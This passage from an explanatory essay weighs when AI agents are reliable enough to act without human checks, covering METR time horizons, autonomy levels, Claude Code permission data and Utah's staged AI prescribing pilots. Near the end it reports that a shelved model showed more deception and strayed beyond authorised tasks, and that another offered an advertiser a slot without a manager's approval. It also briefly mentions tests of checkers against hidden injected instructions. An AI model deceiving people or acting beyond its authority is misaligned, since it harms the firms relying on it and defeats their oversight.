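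Relying on averages also assumes that whoever bears a loss will stay in business to benefit from the savings. Suppose a $20 million company gives an agent 10,000 jobs a year, and one job in a million goes badly enough to destroy the company. With *d* = 0.9, a $50 check prevents only $18 of expected loss per job, so under the formula the company should skip the checks and save $500,000 a year. But it would then have about a 1% chance of ruin each year and a 26% chance over 30 years. The owner of a single company can't average out these losses the way an insurer covering thousands of such companies could.

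The owner couldn't confirm the one-in-a-million figure either, since that would take about three million runs without a failure. Money also may not make up for some harms, such as a patient's death, and the people harmed share none of the savings.

Limiting what an agent can do protects better against such losses than demanding even higher reliability. The shop can block large payments, hold refunds for a day so that staff can cancel them, or require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Researchers at Princeton University consider ways to reverse an agent's actions especially important when no person sees them first.

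Having a person approve every irreversible action needn't take much time. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions appeared irreversible. That is one action in 125, few enough for a person to review properly. However, a model classified each action individually, and about half of the actions were in software engineering. An agent that sends emails or payments all day would need many more approvals.

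### Is a 50% success rate any use?

In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, at 16 hours or more. Some people took this as a sign that AI would soon do most work by itself. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance." He pointed out that there were no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knew whether progress at those levels would continue. Tasks that seemed too easy for Mythos when only 50% success was required would still be challenging at 80%.

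In their 2025 article *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a more basic complaint. They argued that combining a task's length with a 50% success rate gives an arbitrary number, and that the graph doesn't show which tasks a computer can do reliably.

METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% success rates are very similar, and it expects horizons at higher rates to follow a similar trend. It also agrees with part of the criticism. One of the main researchers behind the measure wrote in January that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task.

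Parallel trends show how fast reliability is improving, but Marcus objects mostly to how reliable agents are now. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope would have a 99% horizon of about three minutes. METR could be right that both horizons double every few months, and a firm that needed 99% reliability would still have little use for that agent today. Claude Opus 4.6's results support Marcus's point about current reliability, since the model solved most of METR's longest software tasks at least once but few of them reliably.

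Defenders of the 50% figure can also argue that an agent that succeeds half the time is valuable if someone checks its work. A reader commenting on Marcus's May article describes such an agent as transformative for a researcher who keeps the good results, but disastrous for a firm that sends everything straight to customers.

Whether it is worth using an agent that succeeds 50% of the time and checking its work depends on the job. Suppose a person can do a job perfectly for $200, the agent costs almost nothing to run, and a $50 check catches 90% of the agent's failures, in which case the person redoes the job. The table shows which arrangement is cheapest at each success rate.

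| Cheapest arrangement | A mistake costs $500 | A mistake costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Person does the job | Below 35% | Below 78% |
| Agent does it, person checks | 35% to 81% | 78% to 98.8% |
| Agent works alone | Above 81% | Above 98.8% |

When an agent succeeds on 50% of jobs and a missed mistake costs $500, using the agent costs an average of $165 per job if someone checks its work, including redone work and mistakes that slip through. That is less than the $200 it costs to have a person do the job, but without checking, the agent costs $250. If a missed mistake costs $5,000, the average is $390 even with checking. A 50% horizon is therefore a useful guide only for people who check everything and lose little when they miss a mistake, such as a programmer trying out an idea.

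### Should an agent only have to match a person?

If an agent takes over a person's job, the obvious comparison is with how often that person fails. Demanding perfection could mean keeping a worse system. Maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of human-written fixes, and the professionals METR timed succeeded at about half of the tasks that took around an hour and a half. Human testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

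Some of these rates understate how reliable people are at work. METR says the people it timed often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The professionals in CoworkerBench's simulated office said they would have met most of the requirements they missed if they had been working in their own jobs. A fair comparison would use the failure rate of the people who do the job now, with their usual tools, colleagues and time.

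The person's error rate affects the decision to use an agent much more than the decision to check its work. Suppose the person in the last example gets 5% of the $5,000-risk jobs wrong and nobody checks them. Doing a job by hand then costs $450 on average instead of $200, and a checked agent becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 56% instead of 78%. But the agent still needs a 98.8% success rate to work alone, because checking is still cheap compared with the mistakes it catches. By the same reasoning, the shop should also check the person's work, as many firms do when one programmer reviews another's code.

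Two groups with the same average failure rate can also pose very different risks. If 50 clerks each misread 2% of requests, they will mostly misread different ones, and a colleague may notice the mistakes. Fifty copies of an agent share one model, so they may all misread the same kind of request until someone finds the fault. If the agents handle 300 refunds a day, a misunderstanding that affects one request in ten would produce 210 wrong decisions in a week.

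Matching human reliability is a reasonable minimum for an AI agent that replaces people, if the comparison covers the severity and spread of mistakes as well as their number. But it doesn't justify removing the checks that make people's work safe.

### Degrees of autonomy

There are options between checking everything an agent does and checking nothing. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The table shows how these levels apply to a refund desk.

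| Level | User's role | What the agent does | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, while the user plans and directs | Finds the returns policy for a clerk |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and work, and the user can take over | Drafts the reply while the clerk works out the sum |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Asks how to treat an unusual case |
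| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it is blocked or needs a decision approved | Asks before paying more than $100 |
| 5 | Observer | Decides everything, while the user can only watch or switch it off | Pays every refund |

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these five levels to classify the risks of agents inside companies. It traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea vehicles. The car industry has a similar scale for self-driving.

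Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level of autonomy by testing it with a helper on standby. The agent first tries the tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the helper starts approving or rejecting its actions, then gives more help in later rounds until the agent reaches that rate. The least help the agent needs to reach it determines its level. Someone still has to choose the success rate, and they can use the threshold formula to do so for each kind of job.

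Level 4 depends on the agent recognising which actions need approval and on the user paying attention to the requests. Feng and colleagues warned that users might approve requests without thinking, as most of Anthropic's testers later did. A firm can avoid relying on the agent's recognition by having ordinary software stop listed actions, such as payments above a limit, even if the agent doesn't flag them. It can also use several levels at once, letting the same agent pay small refunds alone while a clerk approves the rest.

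### How much autonomy people grant

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, give it more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

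Anthropic thinks that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That fits the figures, but people who find the product unreliable may also stop using it before 750 sessions. The remaining users would then look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September. The agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although nobody measured whether it asked at the right moments.

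Overall, 73% of actions taken through Anthropic's service for developers appeared to involve a person. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so oversight can shrink just as failure becomes more likely. Anthropic considers its estimates of human involvement an upper bound, because its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none.

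Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. As part of its evidence, it contrasts turns of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours, though it acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, so a user who stops such an agent well before it has done five hours' worth of human work may be judging its reliability correctly.

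Users have since given Claude Code more autonomy, and Anthropic has made more autonomy the default. By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for most individual and team plans. In a sample of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. Users chose their own settings, so different kinds of work may account for some of the gap.

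### Earning autonomy in stages

Utah is testing a more formal way to grant autonomy. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system uses photos of the face and medical information to choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin. It doesn't treat severe acne.

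For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself, and each day a doctor reviews the ones it has issued. After that, doctors review a weekly sample.

The stages gradually reduce the cost of checking. This matters because the service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), and a few minutes of a doctor's time could cost more than that. The limited choice of treatments keeps most losses small, and a daily review can catch a wrong cream before the patient has used much of it.

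By the rule of three, 100 patients without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 3% at 95% confidence, and 500 would rule out one above 0.6%. Whether those limits are low enough depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a review costs $10 and catches 90% of mistakes. If the mistake is a cream that irritates the skin and costs $100 to put right, the review is worth its cost only when the system's success rate is below 88.9%, and even the first 100 patients could show that the rate is higher than that. If the mistake is overlooking a serious condition and costs $50,000, the review is worth its cost unless the mistake affects fewer than one patient in 4,500. Showing that the mistake is that rare would take about 13,500 patients without one.

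A clean record is also unlikely if every disagreement with a doctor counts as a failure. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. At exactly 96%, doctors would disagree about four times in the first 100 patients, and the chance of no disagreement would be under 2%. Many disagreements may be harmless, since two doctors can prefer different creams. Anyone deciding whether to move to the next stage has to separate these from dangerous mistakes. Agreement doesn't prove that the treatment was right either, because a doctor who sees the same photos may miss the same warning sign.

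Weekly samples are more likely to reveal a large decline in reliability than a small one. If doctors reviewed 20 prescriptions a week and the failure rate rose to 5%, they would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks, assuming they recognised every failure they reviewed. If the rate rose to only 1%, the chance would be 18% a week.

Another Utah pilot sets numerical targets for each stage. It tests an AI system from the company Legion that renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the system's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, so they can disagree with at most four in the first stage and nine in the second. These targets apply to the observed rate, so a system whose true rate falls short of them can pass by luck. A system with a true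 disagreement rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage. After four disagreements in 250, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

Doctors have objected to the whole approach. In April, the Utah Medical Board (2026) protested that the state had approved an earlier renewal pilot, run by the company Doctronic, without consulting it. The board argued that each renewal requires a clinical reassessment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the system had to be consistently safe before this changed. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, that stage covers 250 patients, followed by 1,000 whose renewals doctors review afterwards.

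The board's objection is partly about what counts as success. If doctors judge only whether a renewal was acceptable given the information the system had, they may never learn that an examination would have led to a different drug. A staged trial can measure only the failures its reviewers can see. Nolla did work with the board before its own launch.

The legal terms also affect whether a company will check the system's work enough. If the company saves the cost of a review while patients bear the loss, it has a reason to stop reviewing too early. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs, which moves some of that loss back to the company. It also makes clear that the state doesn't endorse the product. Sara Gerke, a law professor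 quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, which leaves open whether the system needs approval as a medical device.

### When the model changes

An agent's reliability record applies to the particular model, tools and kind of work that produced it. If Nolla replaced its model after the second stage without returning to the first, the only medical review of the new model's work would be a weekly sample.

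Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent or its surroundings could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. Renewal would be quicker after a minor update, but it is hard to know which updates are minor. Researchers at Princeton University recommend retesting at regular intervals, because developers update models often and newer ones aren't always more reliable.

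OpenAI's experience in September 2026 shows why a firm can't assume that a newer model is as trustworthy as the one before it. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Both would matter greatly to a firm that had let an earlier model work alone, and a capability test could have missed them.

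OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In CoworkerBench, the model still offered an advertiser a slot without the sales manager's agreement, so passing a developer's tests doesn't settle what a particular firm should authorize it to do.

Even the software that checks agents changes quickly. In July, an outside firm tested Anthropic's automatic checker and a similar one from OpenAI against instructions that attackers had hidden in web pages and files. When Anthropic published the results in August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results.

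A firm can shorten retesting by running the new model on saved cases while the old one keeps doing the work. Staff then need to closely review only the cases where the two disagree, plus a sample where they agree, in case both are wrong. This works best for jobs where the agent's decision doesn't change what happens next. It works less well for a negotiation, because the saved replies were answers to the old model's offers and may not show how the other side would respond to the new model's.

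How often a job comes up determines whether an agent's record can justify letting it work alone. Showing a 99% success rate takes 299 runs without a failure. A shop with 300 refunds a day could collect those in a day, while a firm with ten cases a day would need a month. If that firm changed models every three months, it would have to check every case a third of the time. For a job that comes up once a week, 299 runs would take nearly six years.
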